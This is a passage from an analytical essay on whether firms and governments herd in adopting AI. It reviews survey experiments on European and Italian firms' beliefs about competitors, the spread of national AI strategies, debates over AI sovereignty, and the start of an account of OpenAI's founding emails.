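*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of Italian firms using AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, after rising by about 9 points in the previous four years. This rush is herding in the broad sense, but it doesn't show that any firm influenced another. AI tools had improved for all of them at once, and the Italian government was subsidising investment in digital technology.

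People in the same group often behave alike, and there are two common explanations. Each person may respond to how common the behaviour is in the group, or they may all face similar circumstances. The economist Charles Manski (2006) calls the difficulty of telling these explanations apart the reflection problem. He compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move together. However long an observer watched, they would need to know something about optics to work out which one was moving the other.

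Comparing firms of the same size in the same industry still doesn't show which firm influenced which. If two competitors each invest in AI partly because the other does, their spending rises together. Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* found that influence is difficult to infer from behaviour even when group members share no hidden characteristics.

### Correcting some firms' guesses

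Researchers can get around this problem if firms are wrong about their competitors. They ask each firm what share of similar firms uses AI, then give the true figure to a randomly chosen half of the firms. The figure doesn't change how well AI works, what it costs or what competitors are doing. If the informed firms then plan to invest more than the others, learning the figure must have caused the difference.

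In an invented example, two firms each think 10 per cent of their competitors invest in AI, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Researchers tell only one of them the true figure. That firm now expects 8 percentage points more of its competitors to invest next year than the other firm does, and it plans to put 4 points more of its budget into AI. Its planned AI spending has therefore risen by half a point of its budget for each extra point of competitors it expects to invest. Researchers can estimate how strongly firms respond to what they expect of competitors by averaging such comparisons over thousands of firms, including those that guessed too high.

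An experiment that tells firms about their competitors' AI investment can answer this question only if the news affects plans by changing what firms believe about competitors. A phone call about AI might also remind a manager to spend money on it. Researchers can check by looking at firms whose guesses about competitors were already right. Those firms get the same reminder but learn nothing new, so their plans shouldn't change unless the reminder itself has an effect.

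### What European firms planned to spend

*Innovation without Borders* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind, run in late 2025 as part of a survey by the European Central Bank and the European Commission. Interviewers asked a senior executive at each firm what percentage of similar-sized firms in the same sector had invested in AI by June 2025, first in the firm's own country and then in Germany, France and Italy, the three largest economies in the EU. They then read the true percentages, taken from an earlier round of the survey, to a random half of the firms. Finally, all the firms said how many of these competitors they expected would invest in AI over the next twelve months, and what share of their own investment they expected to put into it.

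The analysis covers 3,316 firms in twelve EU countries. On average, these firms underestimated how common AI investment was by 14 percentage points in their own country and 7 points in the three large economies. Their guesses hardly varied with the actual rate in each country. In every country, firms thought AI investment was more common in the three large economies than in their own, although six of the twelve countries were above the average for those three.

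An interviewer read some firms a few sentences giving the true figures. Those firms expected 27.9 per cent of their domestic competitors to invest in the coming year, compared with 23.6 per cent among firms that did not hear the figures. They also planned to put 10.13 per cent of their own investment into AI, about a fifth more than the 8.33 per cent planned by the other firms.

A mere reminder seems unlikely to explain this, because plans rose most at firms that had guessed far too low, hardly changed at firms that had guessed correctly, and fell at firms that had guessed too high. On average, firms gave the new figure about a third of the weight and their own guess two-thirds. Participants in the laboratory experiments also favoured their own evidence, but the firms had reason for some caution, because the survey was fairly small. Each percentage was based on an average of 56 firms, and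 in one case on only three.

Every informed firm heard about domestic and foreign competitors together, but the researchers could separate the two effects because many firms had been wrong about one group and nearly right about the other. A firm that had guessed correctly about Germany, France and Italy, but much too low about its own country, learned something new only about its domestic competitors. Baumann and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point of domestic competitors expected to invest raises a firm's planned AI share by 0.57 of a point. The estimate for foreign competitors is −0.22, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

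The news raised firms' estimates of the share of competitors investing in AI by 4.3 points for domestic competitors and 3.3 points for foreign ones. Multiplying each increase by its estimated effect and adding the results gives a rise of 1.7 points in planned AI spending, close to the 1.8-point difference observed between informed and uninformed firms.

It is less clear that the news persuaded any firm to start investing in AI. About three-quarters of the uninformed firms already expected to invest in it, and the estimated effect on whether a firm would invest at all is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much firms spend than about entry.

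### Robots but not AI in Italy

Cullen and colleagues ran a similar experiment in the Bank of Italy's survey in early 2025, covering 3,079 firms with at least 20 employees. They asked firms to guess what share of similar firms was using robots, AI or both. The average guess was 24.6 percentage points too low, and 93 per cent of firms guessed at least 2.5 points too low.

Some of this gap may come from disagreement about what counts as using AI. The Bank of Italy estimated that about 28 per cent of firms used it in 2025, while an EU survey that includes smaller firms and words its questions differently put the Italian figure at 8.2 per cent. The figure the researchers gave firms also counted those that had only planned to adopt AI or robots by the end of 2024. Managers who guessed low may have used a stricter definition.

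The news raised the share of competitors that firms expected to use these technologies by 2027 from 19.3 to 27.4 per cent. It also raised the share of firms that themselves planned to use robots from 37.6 to 44.3 per cent. But it had no significant effect on plans to use either kind of AI in the survey, predictive (which makes forecasts or classifications) or generative (which produces text or images).

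The table shows how much a firm's own plans change when it expects one more percentage point of its competitors to invest or to use the technology. The ranges, calculated from the published standard errors, cover the values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Experiment | What the firm plans | Effect of one extra point of competitors | 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve EU countries, domestic competitors | Share of its investment going into AI | 0.57 | 0.24 to 0.90 |
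| Twelve EU countries, foreign competitors | Share of its investment going into AI | −0.22 | −0.53 to 0.09 |
| Twelve EU countries, domestic competitors | Whether to invest in AI at all | 0.54 | −0.22 to 1.31 |
| Italy | Whether to use robots | 0.70 | 0.31 to 1.10 |
| Italy | Whether to use predictive AI | 0.02 | −0.46 to 0.50 |
| Italy | Whether to use generative AI | 0.07 | −0.39 to 0.52 |

The two experiments seem to disagree about AI because they measured different things. The Italian experiment mainly measured whether a firm would use AI at all, and even a small trial counted as use. The European experiment also found no clear effect on that kind of decision. It did find a clear effect on how much firms would spend, but a firm could double its AI budget without changing its answer to the Italian question.

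Cullen and colleagues suggest two other reasons why robots and AI might differ. About half of the uninformed firms already planned to use each kind of AI by 2027, which left less room for an increase. And most firms that used AI were only experimenting with it, whereas firms with robots tended to use them heavily, so a competitor's robots may have seemed the more urgent threat. The wording could also have mattered, because the firms heard a single figure for robots and AI combined, and a manufacturer may well have assumed that most of it was robots.

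In the Italian experiment, about 95 per cent of the firms filled in the questionnaire themselves, so they could read the true figure and then go back and correct their guess. Some evidently did, because the informed firms' guesses were suspiciously accurate. The researchers therefore replaced all the guesses with predictions based on the characteristics of uninformed firms. The estimate of 0.70 depends on these predictions, but the rise in robot plans from 37.6 to 44.3 per cent doesn't.

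Managers may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, or avoided sounding backward after hearing that many competitors use advanced technology. Cullen and colleagues think this is unlikely, since it should have affected answers about AI as well as robots. In the European experiment, managers who wanted to sound modern would presumably have responded to the figures for Germany and France too. These arguments are reasonable, but records of actual purchases would be better evidence.

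### Were the firms learning or keeping up?

The average effect can't show whether firms were learning from their competitors or trying to keep up with them, since both motives lead to more investment. The difference between domestic and foreign competitors can't distinguish these motives either. Domestic firms compete more directly for the same customers, but they also face similar laws, wages and languages, so their choices are better evidence of whether AI would be profitable at home.

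News about foreign firms' AI investment had almost no overall effect on the plans of firms in the experiment, which perhaps fits rivalry a little better than learning. The news was about firms in the same sector and of a similar size, and a furniture maker in Vienna should be able to learn something useful about AI from one in Milan. Firms did use the news to predict what their domestic competitors would do. If they were mainly trying to find out whether AI works, it is odd that they ignored this evidence in their own plans, unless they thought conditions abroad were very different.

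Both teams tried to separate the motives by comparing markets. A monopolist can learn from firms in other markets but has no competitors to fear. So if firms respond mainly out of rivalry, the effect should be weaker where a few firms dominate. Both teams measured dominance with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of firms' market shares. Ten equal firms score 0.1, two equal firms score 0.5 and a monopolist scores 1.

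In the European experiment, the effect of beliefs about domestic competitors was 0.80 in less concentrated markets and 0.42 in more concentrated ones, as the rivalry explanation predicts. In Italy, the effect on robot plans was instead larger in more concentrated markets (0.73) than in less concentrated ones (0.57). Neither difference is statistically significant.

The European difference looks even weaker on closer inspection. For each point by which a firm had underestimated its domestic competitors, the news raised its planned AI share by almost the same amount in less concentrated markets (0.144 of a point) as in more concentrated ones (0.135). The estimates of 0.80 and 0.42 differ mainly because the researchers divide these responses by how much the news changed firms' expectations, and it appears to have changed them only about half as much in the less concentrated markets. Baumann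 and colleagues advise caution because that smaller change is poorly measured.

They also found larger effects among firms with low sales, firms that export little and firms whose products are hard to trade across borders. All three results fit the rivalry explanation, but each comparison includes one group with the same measurement problem. The groups probably also overlap, since small firms tend to export less, so the results aren't independent evidence.

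The experiment's public registration, *Innovation Across Borders* (Baumann 2025), listed a comparison of firms with good and poor access to credit but did not mention market concentration. Comparing firms by market concentration wasn't an arbitrary choice, because the Italian study had done the same. Still, the more ways researchers divide their data, the more likely some pattern is to appear by chance.

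Better data wouldn't solve a more basic problem, which is that rivalry can be fierce in a concentrated market. In the earlier example, two companies shared the whole market, and fear of the other was each company's only reason to invest. Learning might also be stronger in a market with many firms, where the same percentage represents more separate decisions. The Italian study also measured concentration across just eleven broad sectors, such as "Transport, Storage and Communication", in which most firms don't compete with each other.

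*Firms' AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2024) describes a more promising approach, a planned German experiment that would divide about 6,000 firms into three groups. One would hear about studies in which generative AI had greatly improved productivity, another would hear how many firms in its industry used AI, and the third would hear nothing. The studies are evidence about the technology but not about what competitors are doing, while the industry figures could prompt either learning or fear.

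*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) found that firms became more optimistic about AI's potential to raise productivity after receiving the information, but no more certain about it. This was true of both initially doubtful and initially keen firms. To the extent that the industry figures had this effect, firms were learning about the technology from one another.

The industry figures also affected firms differently depending on whether they already used AI. Those that did cut their prices. This looks like rivalry, since a firm that learns its competitors have the same cost-saving tool can expect them to charge less. Firms that did not yet use AI became more optimistic about their own business. They seem to have taken their competitors' choices as good news about a technology they could adopt too, since fear of falling behind would, on its own, have made them expect worse business.

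Both motives therefore seem to have been at work in Germany, but neither the experimental results nor the comparisons between markets show how much each contributed. In a cleaner test, researchers would tell some firms that their competitors had invested only because a government grant covered the whole cost. If those firms still planned to invest more, they would be responding to rivalry.

### Could adoption feed on itself?

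If firms invest more when they expect competitors to, a small push could set off a much larger wave. Suppose that a subsidy leads one extra percentage point of firms to use robots. If other firms come to expect this, and respond by 0.7 of a point for each point, then a further 0.7 of a point will adopt. That leads another 0.5 to adopt, then 0.35 and so on. With a slope of b, the total is

1 + b + b² + b³ + ... = 1/(1 − b)

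which comes to about 3.4 points when b is the Italian estimate of 0.704. The original push has more than tripled, but each round is smaller than the last, so the process dies out. If b were above one, each round would be larger than the last, and adoption would keep growing until no firms were left or something else, such as crowding, stopped it.

The Italian range for robots is 0.31 to 1.10. At the low end, the total effect would be only about 1.4 times the original push, and at the high end adoption would keep growing without levelling off. The estimate itself suggests a strong response that eventually fades, but the data don't quite rule out this unending growth.

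Even the figure of 3.4 is probably too high, because 0.704 measures how a firm's plans for robots respond to the share of competitors using robots or AI. A firm that already uses AI counts toward that share, so buying its first robot doesn't raise the share. If half of the new robot users would have used AI anyway, the effective slope is about 0.35, and an initial increase of one point grows to only about 1.5 points.

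Putting the European estimate of 0.57 into the formula would be a worse mistake. The estimate relates the share of competitors that invest in AI to the share of a firm's budget that goes into AI, and these are different kinds of quantity. Suppose every firm that already invests in AI raises AI's share of its budget from 8 to 10 per cent, and no other firm starts investing. Spending on AI rises by a quarter, but the share of firms that invest stays the same. Other firms responding to that share would have no reason to change their spending, so there would be no second round, however large the estimate.

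Baumann and colleagues estimate that raising the expected share of domestic firms investing in AI by a tenth, from 23.6 to 26 per cent, would raise the share of its budget that a firm plans to spend on AI by about 16 per cent. This ratio of 1.6 is above one, but it doesn't imply runaway growth, because it compares a number of firms with a share of a budget.

Of the European estimates, only the one for whether a firm invests in AI at all has the right units. At 0.54, it implies that feedback between firms would roughly double an initial increase in adoption. But its range runs from below zero to 1.31, so it is compatible with both no feedback and runaway adoption. The researchers' theoretical model can't settle which is right, because they assumed that firms respond less than one for one to other firms' investment.

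Each round of feedback also requires firms to notice what their competitors have done, and the experiments show that they often don't. The researchers could change firms' plans because the firms had missed so much of their competitors' investment. If nobody tells firms what their competitors are doing, encouraging one group to invest might lead others to follow slowly or not at all. The strength of the response could also change as adoption grows. An estimate from a time when firms expected about a quarter of their competitors to invest is weak evidence of what they would do if nearly all had.

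### Ordinary firms and frontier developers

More than half of the firms in the European experiment had fewer than 15 employees. They worked in construction, industry, trade and services, and most often said they used AI to improve their main business processes. About 70 per cent used it in some form, but only 9 per cent used it significantly. "Investing in AI" at such a firm might mean paying for a chatbot or invoice-sorting software.

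A builder who tries an AI scheduling tool can cancel it if it doesn't help, and a competitor can buy the same tool without making it less useful to anyone else. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, commits far more money, much of which it can't recover, and may be competing for a market that only a few companies can share. Crowding should therefore discourage investment more at the frontier, but the greater loss from being left behind should also encourage it more. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

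Frontier developers also have less to learn from an interviewer about who else is in the race, because their main competitors announce new models and many people are paid to study them. European firms' weak response to foreign competitors doesn't show that frontier developers ignore rivals abroad, since a company building models in California may regard one in China as a direct rival.

The European and Italian results are also about plans, which firms may not carry out. The Italian firms might later have found that robots were too expensive, or forgotten about the idea. The AEA RCT Registry's *An Experiment on AI Adoption*, the plan for the Italian study, proposed surveying some of the firms again a year later. In Germany, Menkhoff did follow firms for a year, and found that the information had made AI adoption more likely where the survey respondent had a lot of say in the firm's decisions.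 It makes sense that informing someone without that influence would change little. The result is still the best evidence from these experiments that information can change what firms do as well as what they plan. Menkhoff connects it to firms' new beliefs about productivity, which suggests that fear of competitors was not the whole explanation.

None of these experiments measured whether the extra investment paid off. Baumann and colleagues and Cullen and colleagues both suggest that governments could encourage adoption with information campaigns, since firms may be investing too little because they don't realise how much others are doing. Such campaigns would help if firms learned about a technology that suited them. But if firms were only trying to keep up, each might spend more without gaining an advantage, like the two companies that ended up with 60 each instead of 100.

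Accurate information about competitors can raise or lower investment. It raised investment here because most firms had underestimated their competitors, but the European firms that had overestimated them cut their plans when they learned the facts. In an industry where companies exaggerate how many rivals are racing, or how hard, the same kind of announcement should reduce their spending.

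## Did governments copy one another's AI strategies?

In Baumann and colleagues' experiment, news from abroad hardly affected how much firms planned to spend. Firms can compare themselves with others in their own country, but a national government has only foreign peers, so any AI strategy it copied or feared was another country's.

Canada published its AI strategy in March 2017, and China and Finland published theirs later that year. In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) counted 49 countries with published strategies by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. They searched 205 states, including some outside the United Nations. Of the 110 without a published strategy, about 30 were writing one.

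Totals differ because researchers count different things. Faveri and Bhasin include only national documents devoted entirely to AI, which leaves out digital strategies with a chapter on AI. Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, counts more than 80 countries by mid-2025.

### Four ways a policy can spread

Political scientists call it **policy diffusion** when one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that others adopt it. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, distinguish four explanations for it: learning, competition, emulation and coercion.

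A government learns from others when what they do changes its view of whether a policy works. Ideally it would wait for their results. But dozens of governments published AI strategies within four years of Canada's, which was probably too soon to tell whether Canada's had done any good. Early followers could learn little except that other governments had thought a strategy worthwhile, much as Carol learned from Ann's and Bob's choices. An information cascade could form in these conditions.

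Competition can affect whether a government publishes an AI strategy without changing what it believes about AI. Another country's strategy may draw away researchers, start-ups and investment, which is a payoff externality. Governments can also respond to strategies they expect others to publish, as well as those already published. In December 2018, CIFAR's *Building an AI World* reported that ten more governments intended to release strategies in the coming year. An official who read this could expect more competition, which might be a reason to hurry, or a reason for a small country not to bother if it would have to outbid richer ones for the same researchers.

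Emulation means copying other governments in order to look modern or respectable.

In coercion, an outsider changes what a government gains or loses by its decision. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) gives the example of powerful countries and international lenders threatening sanctions or promising aid to get governments to adopt free trade and tight budgets. Nobody seems to have forced a country to write an AI strategy, though the European Commission applied mild pressure in December 2018 when it encouraged every member state to have one by mid-2019.

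Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons reviewed research on an earlier wave, the spread of free-market policies. They found strong support for competition and emulation as explanations, but little for textbook rational learning, which requires more information and better inference than governments can manage. Learning should be at least as hard with AI strategies, because nobody knows how a country's economy would have done without its strategy.

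### How separate decisions can look like copying

Governments can produce the pattern that researchers usually take for diffusion without ever looking at one another. Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008) show this in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* by comparing two versions of a model. In both, each government knows where a new policy stands politically but not how well it works. It can try the policy, see how it performs, and then keep it or return to the old one. In the first version governments learn only from their own trials, and in the second they also learn from everyone else's. The two versions produce such similar patterns of adoption that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from governments learning independently.

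In an invented example, 60 rich countries are allied with one another, and so are 60 poor ones. Each year, a rich government without an AI strategy has a 30 per cent chance of writing one and a poor government has a 5 per cent chance, regardless of what other governments do. After three years, about two-thirds of the rich countries and one-seventh of the poor ones have strategies. A researcher will then find that, among governments still without a strategy, those whose allies have mostly adopted one are six times as likely as the rest to do so in the following year, even though no government is copying another. The link disappears if she compares rich countries only with other rich ones, but to do that she has to know that wealth matters.

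Fewer governments experiment in the version of the model where they can see others' results, because each has a reason to let another go first, like Dora and Eric with their investments.

Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, proposes another sign of copying. He simulated 49 states that repeatedly chose between two policies, one of which worked better. Some states learned only from their own experience and others mainly from their neighbours'. Clusters of neighbours with the same policy were poor evidence of copying. A state that reversed its decision one or more times, without any change in its politics, was better evidence. This sign is hard to look for in AI strategies because governments tend to update them rather than repeal them.

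The number of governments with AI strategies grew much as it would have if each had decided separately. Assuming that all 205 governments could have adopted a strategy from the start of 2017, about 6.6 per cent of those still without one adopted one each year up to 2020, 6.3 per cent in 2021 and 2022, and 7.1 per cent from 2023 to 2025. If each new strategy had put more pressure on the remaining governments, this rate should have risen. The rate also changed little after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

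But a steady rate of adoption doesn't prove that governments decided separately. The keenest governments usually adopt strategies first, which lowers the rate over time, but growing pressure on the others could have offset that decline. A cascade could also produce a steady rate if each government followed the others whenever the question happened to reach its cabinet.

A proper test would track each country year by year to identify what led it to adopt a strategy when it did. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI strategies. The closest is *Role of International Organizations and Formal Alliances in the Global Diffusion* (Kostyuk and Sidorova, 2024), which covers national cybersecurity strategies. Of the 160 countries in its data, 97 adopted a first cybersecurity strategy between 1999 and 2018.

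Kostyuk and Sidorova found no clear sign that governments that had suffered major cyberattacks adopted strategies sooner, as they should have if they were responding only to their own problems. Their allies' decisions mattered more. A country whose allies had adopted one standard deviation more strategies than average was about 25 per cent more likely to adopt one in a given year, with a plausible range of 6 to 47 per cent. The study detected no influence between countries that shared an official language, which counts somewhat against the idea that governments imitate those they find familiar.

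The same study also gives some support to the idea that governments decided independently. A comparable difference in how many people used the internet more than doubled a country's chance of adopting an AI strategy, a much larger effect than allies had. Allies may also resemble one another in ways the researchers didn't measure, like the rich countries in the invented example.

Even where allies did influence a government, they may not have done so through a cascade. In 2014 the Organization of American States helped Jamaica's government draft its first cybersecurity strategy at a two-day event in Kingston. Jamaica got expert advice, which is more useful than just knowing that other countries had strategies.

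### What the strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin have made the most detailed comparison of the AI strategies themselves. They left out countries whose strategies they couldn't obtain or read in English, and counted updated versions as separate documents, which gave them 74 national strategies. They listed the goals, methods and principles that recurred in these, then went through every strategy again, marking each item as present or absent and copying out the passage that supported the decision.

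| Item | Strategies that include it, out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

The 59 strategies that aim at leadership are weaker evidence of a race than they appear, because Faveri and Bhasin's category is broad. It covers ambitions to lead a region as well as the world, and its sub-headings include innovation, sustainability and international cooperation. A government can also promise leadership in a strategy's foreword while planning for something much more modest. Radu examined 25 countries more closely and found that only a minority had explicit ambitions to lead on technical standards and hardware, while most deferred to existing international standards.

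National security comes up in fewer AI strategies than talk of an arms race would suggest. Faveri and Bhasin point out that governments may put military uses of AI in separate defence strategies, so the count of 15 probably understates how many governments worry about them.

Faveri and Bhasin conclude that national strategies are converging, and that this sped up after 2020. Their figures are better evidence that the strategies are similar than that they are becoming more similar. Research support appears in 71 of the 74 strategies, so at most three early ones can have lacked it, which leaves little room for later strategies to converge on it. Faveri and Bhasin also acknowledge that the yearly totals depend on how many strategies came out each year, from three in 2017 to 18 in 2019.

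Governments' AI strategies can be similar because they share a source, even if no government copied another. *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, reports that the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, now influence policy in more than 70 countries. Governments also hire the same advisers. *Framing a National AI Strategy with ASPIRE*, from the consultancy BCG, presents a six-part framework for helping governments write AI strategies and describes BCG's review of about 50 existing ones. A client may therefore pick up ideas from dozens of other governments' strategies without reading them. A government that then treats the client's strategy as an independent judgement would be counting the same opinions twice.

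AI strategies may resemble one another partly because there are few different things for them to say. Almost any government's strategy would probably support research and ethical use, even if it copied nothing. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) compares governments' public lists of the AI systems they use, and warns that these lists may be similar because administrators face similar problems or have a limited vocabulary for AI.

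Faveri and Bhasin also compared national strategies with those of regional bodies. African countries' strategies were closest to their regional one, the African Union's, perhaps because governments with few AI specialists used it as a template. European Union members' strategies matched the Commission's on economic goals and regulation, but the Commission document used for the comparison dates from 2025, after most of the national ones. Most of the members therefore can't have copied it, though they may have drawn on the Commission's 2018 plan.

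J.P. Singh, whose team analyses AI policy by computer, found regional groupings too. He reports in Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance* that EU countries cluster around balancing competitiveness with ethical and social concerns, and Latin American countries around building on existing digital infrastructure. Spain appears in both groups, while China and the United States belong to no group. Singh takes the groupings as a sign that governments learn from and emulate one another. The Spanish case supports him, since Spain shares a language with most of Latin America and laws with the EU. But countries in the same region also have similar economies and problems, so Volden and colleagues' objection applies here too.

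### China in 2017

Documents from individual decisions can show what officials were looking at, which comparing texts in bulk cannot. China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. In *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh quote the plan's opening argument that the world's major developed countries regarded AI as a major strategy for increasing their competitiveness and security, and that China therefore had to seize the initiative.

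The Chinese plan's drafters were therefore watching foreign governments, probably the United States most closely. Few national plans existed by then. HIIG's *Der Wettlauf der Staaten um künstliche Intelligenz* (2018) recounts that the Obama administration had published three reports on AI between October and December 2016. This doesn't show that the drafters took their policies from the American reports.

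AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, may have mattered as much. It beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016 and the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, two months before the plan. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who once ran Google's business in China, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The matches were public evidence of what AI could do, which any government could judge for itself, but they also showed China that a foreign company was ahead.

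China's government had already named AI as one of 11 emerging growth sectors in 2015 and started a three-year AI programme in 2016, so it didn't need either event to become interested. Foreign moves more likely affected the timing and ambition of the 2017 plan than the decision to support AI. The plan's language fits fear of a rival better than a cascade, since the drafters show no sign of having doubted AI's value. However, officials who want a large budget have a reason to stress foreign competition, and whether China and the United States have really been racing is a separate question.

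### France in 2018 and 2025

France decided early to draw up a national AI strategy. In September 2017, two months after China's plan, the prime minister asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to write a report for it. Villani's team heard from about 400 experts, and more than 1,600 people took part in a public consultation. The report proposed concentrating on four areas, partly because French industry was strong in them: health, transport, the environment, and defence and security. In March 2018, President Emmanuel Macron announced 1.5 billion euros for AI but, of those four areas, mentioned only health and transport.

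A government that gathers this much evidence of its own is hardly copying a template. But the prime minister had asked Villani to write a strategy, not to advise on whether France needed one, so the experts could change its contents but probably not whether it appeared. A cascade could therefore have led France to decide to have a strategy without determining what went into it. However, so few strategies had been published by September 2017 that France had few examples to follow.

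On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to 500 billion dollars on data centres in the United States. On 9 February, Macron announced 109 billion euros of private investment in AI in France and called it the French equivalent of Stargate. Two days later, at a summit in Paris, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise 200 billion euros for AI across the EU, about three-quarters of it from private investors.

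Leaders seldom name a foreign project so plainly as their yardstick. But the summit had been in preparation for months, and investors are unlikely to have put together deals of this size in under three weeks, so Stargate probably affected how Macron and von der Leyen presented the money more than how much there was. Like the release of ChatGPT, Stargate was both a competitor's move and a source of evidence. It suggested that well-informed companies expected AI to need enormous amounts of computing. It is unclear from Macron's remark whether the competition or the evidence mattered to him.

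### When the influence is certain

China's provinces are a useful comparison because their governments openly cited the national plan. Khanal and colleagues found that 24 of the 31 provincial-level governments followed it with long-term AI plans of their own. Provinces with more money, companies and universities tended to take longer. Beijing, the richest, took nearly six years, while Guizhou, one of the poorest, took 70 days. There were exceptions, such as wealthy Zhejiang, which took only 136 days. Khanal and colleagues suspect that some of the fastest provinces copied the central plan to show loyalty, while richer ones adapted it to their needs.

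Even under this pressure from above, the provinces had different aims from the central government. The national plan mentions international competition or competitiveness 14 times and national security eight times, compared with 11 and four times in all the provincial plans combined. Provincial officials wrote instead about local growth, and some wrote about other provinces. A main reason Anhui's government gave for its plan was that other provinces already had plans and were seeking an advantage in regional competition.

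That is unusually direct evidence that one government's plan prompted another's for competitive reasons. The provinces' targets suggest that such competition may also lead governments to set goals they cannot all meet. The central government wanted the core AI industry to have an output of 150 billion yuan in 2020, while the targets of the provinces that set one added up to about 432 billion. The centre may have been cautious, but several provinces may also have been counting on attracting the same companies.

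The provinces also show that differences in content are weak evidence of independence. Their governments had all read the same plan and had orders to act on it, yet many produced documents with different priorities.

### The case for independent judgement

Governments had good reasons to take an interest in AI independently of one another. Machine learning was improving quickly in the years before 2017, and officials everywhere could read about the same results. A strategy also takes only a few months of staff time to write, so a government that expects even a modest benefit from AI can justify writing one without first seeing many others do so.

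The strategies reflect local needs. Jamaica's 2024 strategy stresses digital skills for its citizens, while Italy's from the same year concentrates on industrial competitiveness. LSE Business Review's *How countries write their AI futures* describes an analysis that found governments combined priorities in more varied ways than one would expect from the familiar American, European and Chinese models.

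Similar circumstances can produce similar policies even in rival countries. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War* reports an analysis of 200 American and Chinese policy documents, which compared technology centres such as California and Guangdong with less developed regions such as Montana and Qinghai. The analysis found common ground between local governments across the two national systems, although officials in Montana seem unlikely to have copied those in Qinghai.

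Shared evidence explains why so many governments became interested in AI, but not why they all responded with the same kind of document. They needn't have got that idea from Canada. Kostyuk and Sidorova count 97 countries that had written national cybersecurity strategies by the end of 2018, so the format was familiar to many civil servants before their governments turned to AI.

Overall, the evidence is consistent with governments having their own reasons to care about AI and taking some of their timing and language from abroad. Evidence for a cascade in the strict sense is missing. Showing one would require a record of a government that published a strategy because so many others had, even though its own advisers had concluded that doing so was pointless.

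### Sovereign models and the cost of thinking in races

Governments have set more expensive goals in their recent AI strategies. Faveri and Bhasin report that by 2025 most major economies had updated their strategies or were doing so, with more weight on access to computing and control over national data. Governments often call this aim AI sovereignty, meaning the ability to develop and control AI without depending on foreigners. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, prefers the term "AI nationalism". In her account, AI nationalism took hold in the United States after China made AI a national priority, then spread to many American allies.

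Far fewer governments have joined this second wave. Aaronson says that most countries have not adopted nationalist AI policies, and that most can't match sums like the EU's 200 billion or the 40 billion dollars that Saudi Arabia announced in 2024. Almost any country can afford to write a strategy, but most can't afford to build a sovereign frontier model.

A government may also want its own computing even if it isn't racing anyone. Suppose a national computing centre costs 10, and a country would lose 150 if its foreign supplier cut it off. If the chance of a cutoff is 5 per cent, the expected loss is 7.5 and the centre isn't worth building. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is 15 and the centre is worth building. News about export controls would change this decision, but news that another country had built a centre would not. If a trusted ally built one and offered to share it, the country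 would have less reason to build its own, which makes such centres strategic substitutes.

The economist Diane Coyle thinks that talk of a race obscures this kind of calculation. In the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), she argues that the leading AI companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and that people wrongly project this fight onto countries. AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, and a country can benefit from it without having invented it. The race metaphor turns policy into a choice of sides, which harms what she calls "middle powers", the OECD and middle-income countries other than the United States and China.

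Coyle advises these governments to work out where they depend on foreign suppliers and what they can offer in return. No country makes everything that AI requires, and about two-thirds of world trade in manufactured goods consists of components. She points to Vietnam, which combines a large domestic technology company and research on local-language models with foreign partnerships. She also recommends open-source models and government purchases that support domestic suppliers.

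In terms of the earlier race for a prize of 100, Coyle is saying that D, the loss if a rival wins, is small for most countries because they can buy what the winner makes. The best objection comes from her own essay, which describes how the United States uses its control of key infrastructure to punish governments that don't comply, so buying from the winner could expose a country to similar punishment. But a country can reduce that risk without winning the race, by finding a second supplier or using open models.

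It is less clear how many governments the metaphor has misled. Coyle's main example of poor policy is Britain, where the government pays for computing and research without connecting them to institutions that would use the results. It also favours AI companies in its industrial strategy while relaxing competition enforcement against the dominant technology firms. But poor coordination between departments could produce these inconsistencies even if nobody believed in a race.

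## Did companies start building frontier models because they expected rivals to?

The AI companies whose rivalry Coyle describes have left better records of their thinking than most governments have. Lawsuits have forced several of them to hand over early emails in which executives argued about AI. An email from 2015 is better evidence of a motive than an interview from 2025, because its author could not adjust the story to fit the success of ChatGPT. But the emails are a biased sample. Many come from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, describes the latest batch as a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

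### OpenAI's fear of Google

On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk by email that he thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a project to recruit many of the 50 or so best researchers. The project became OpenAI that December. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

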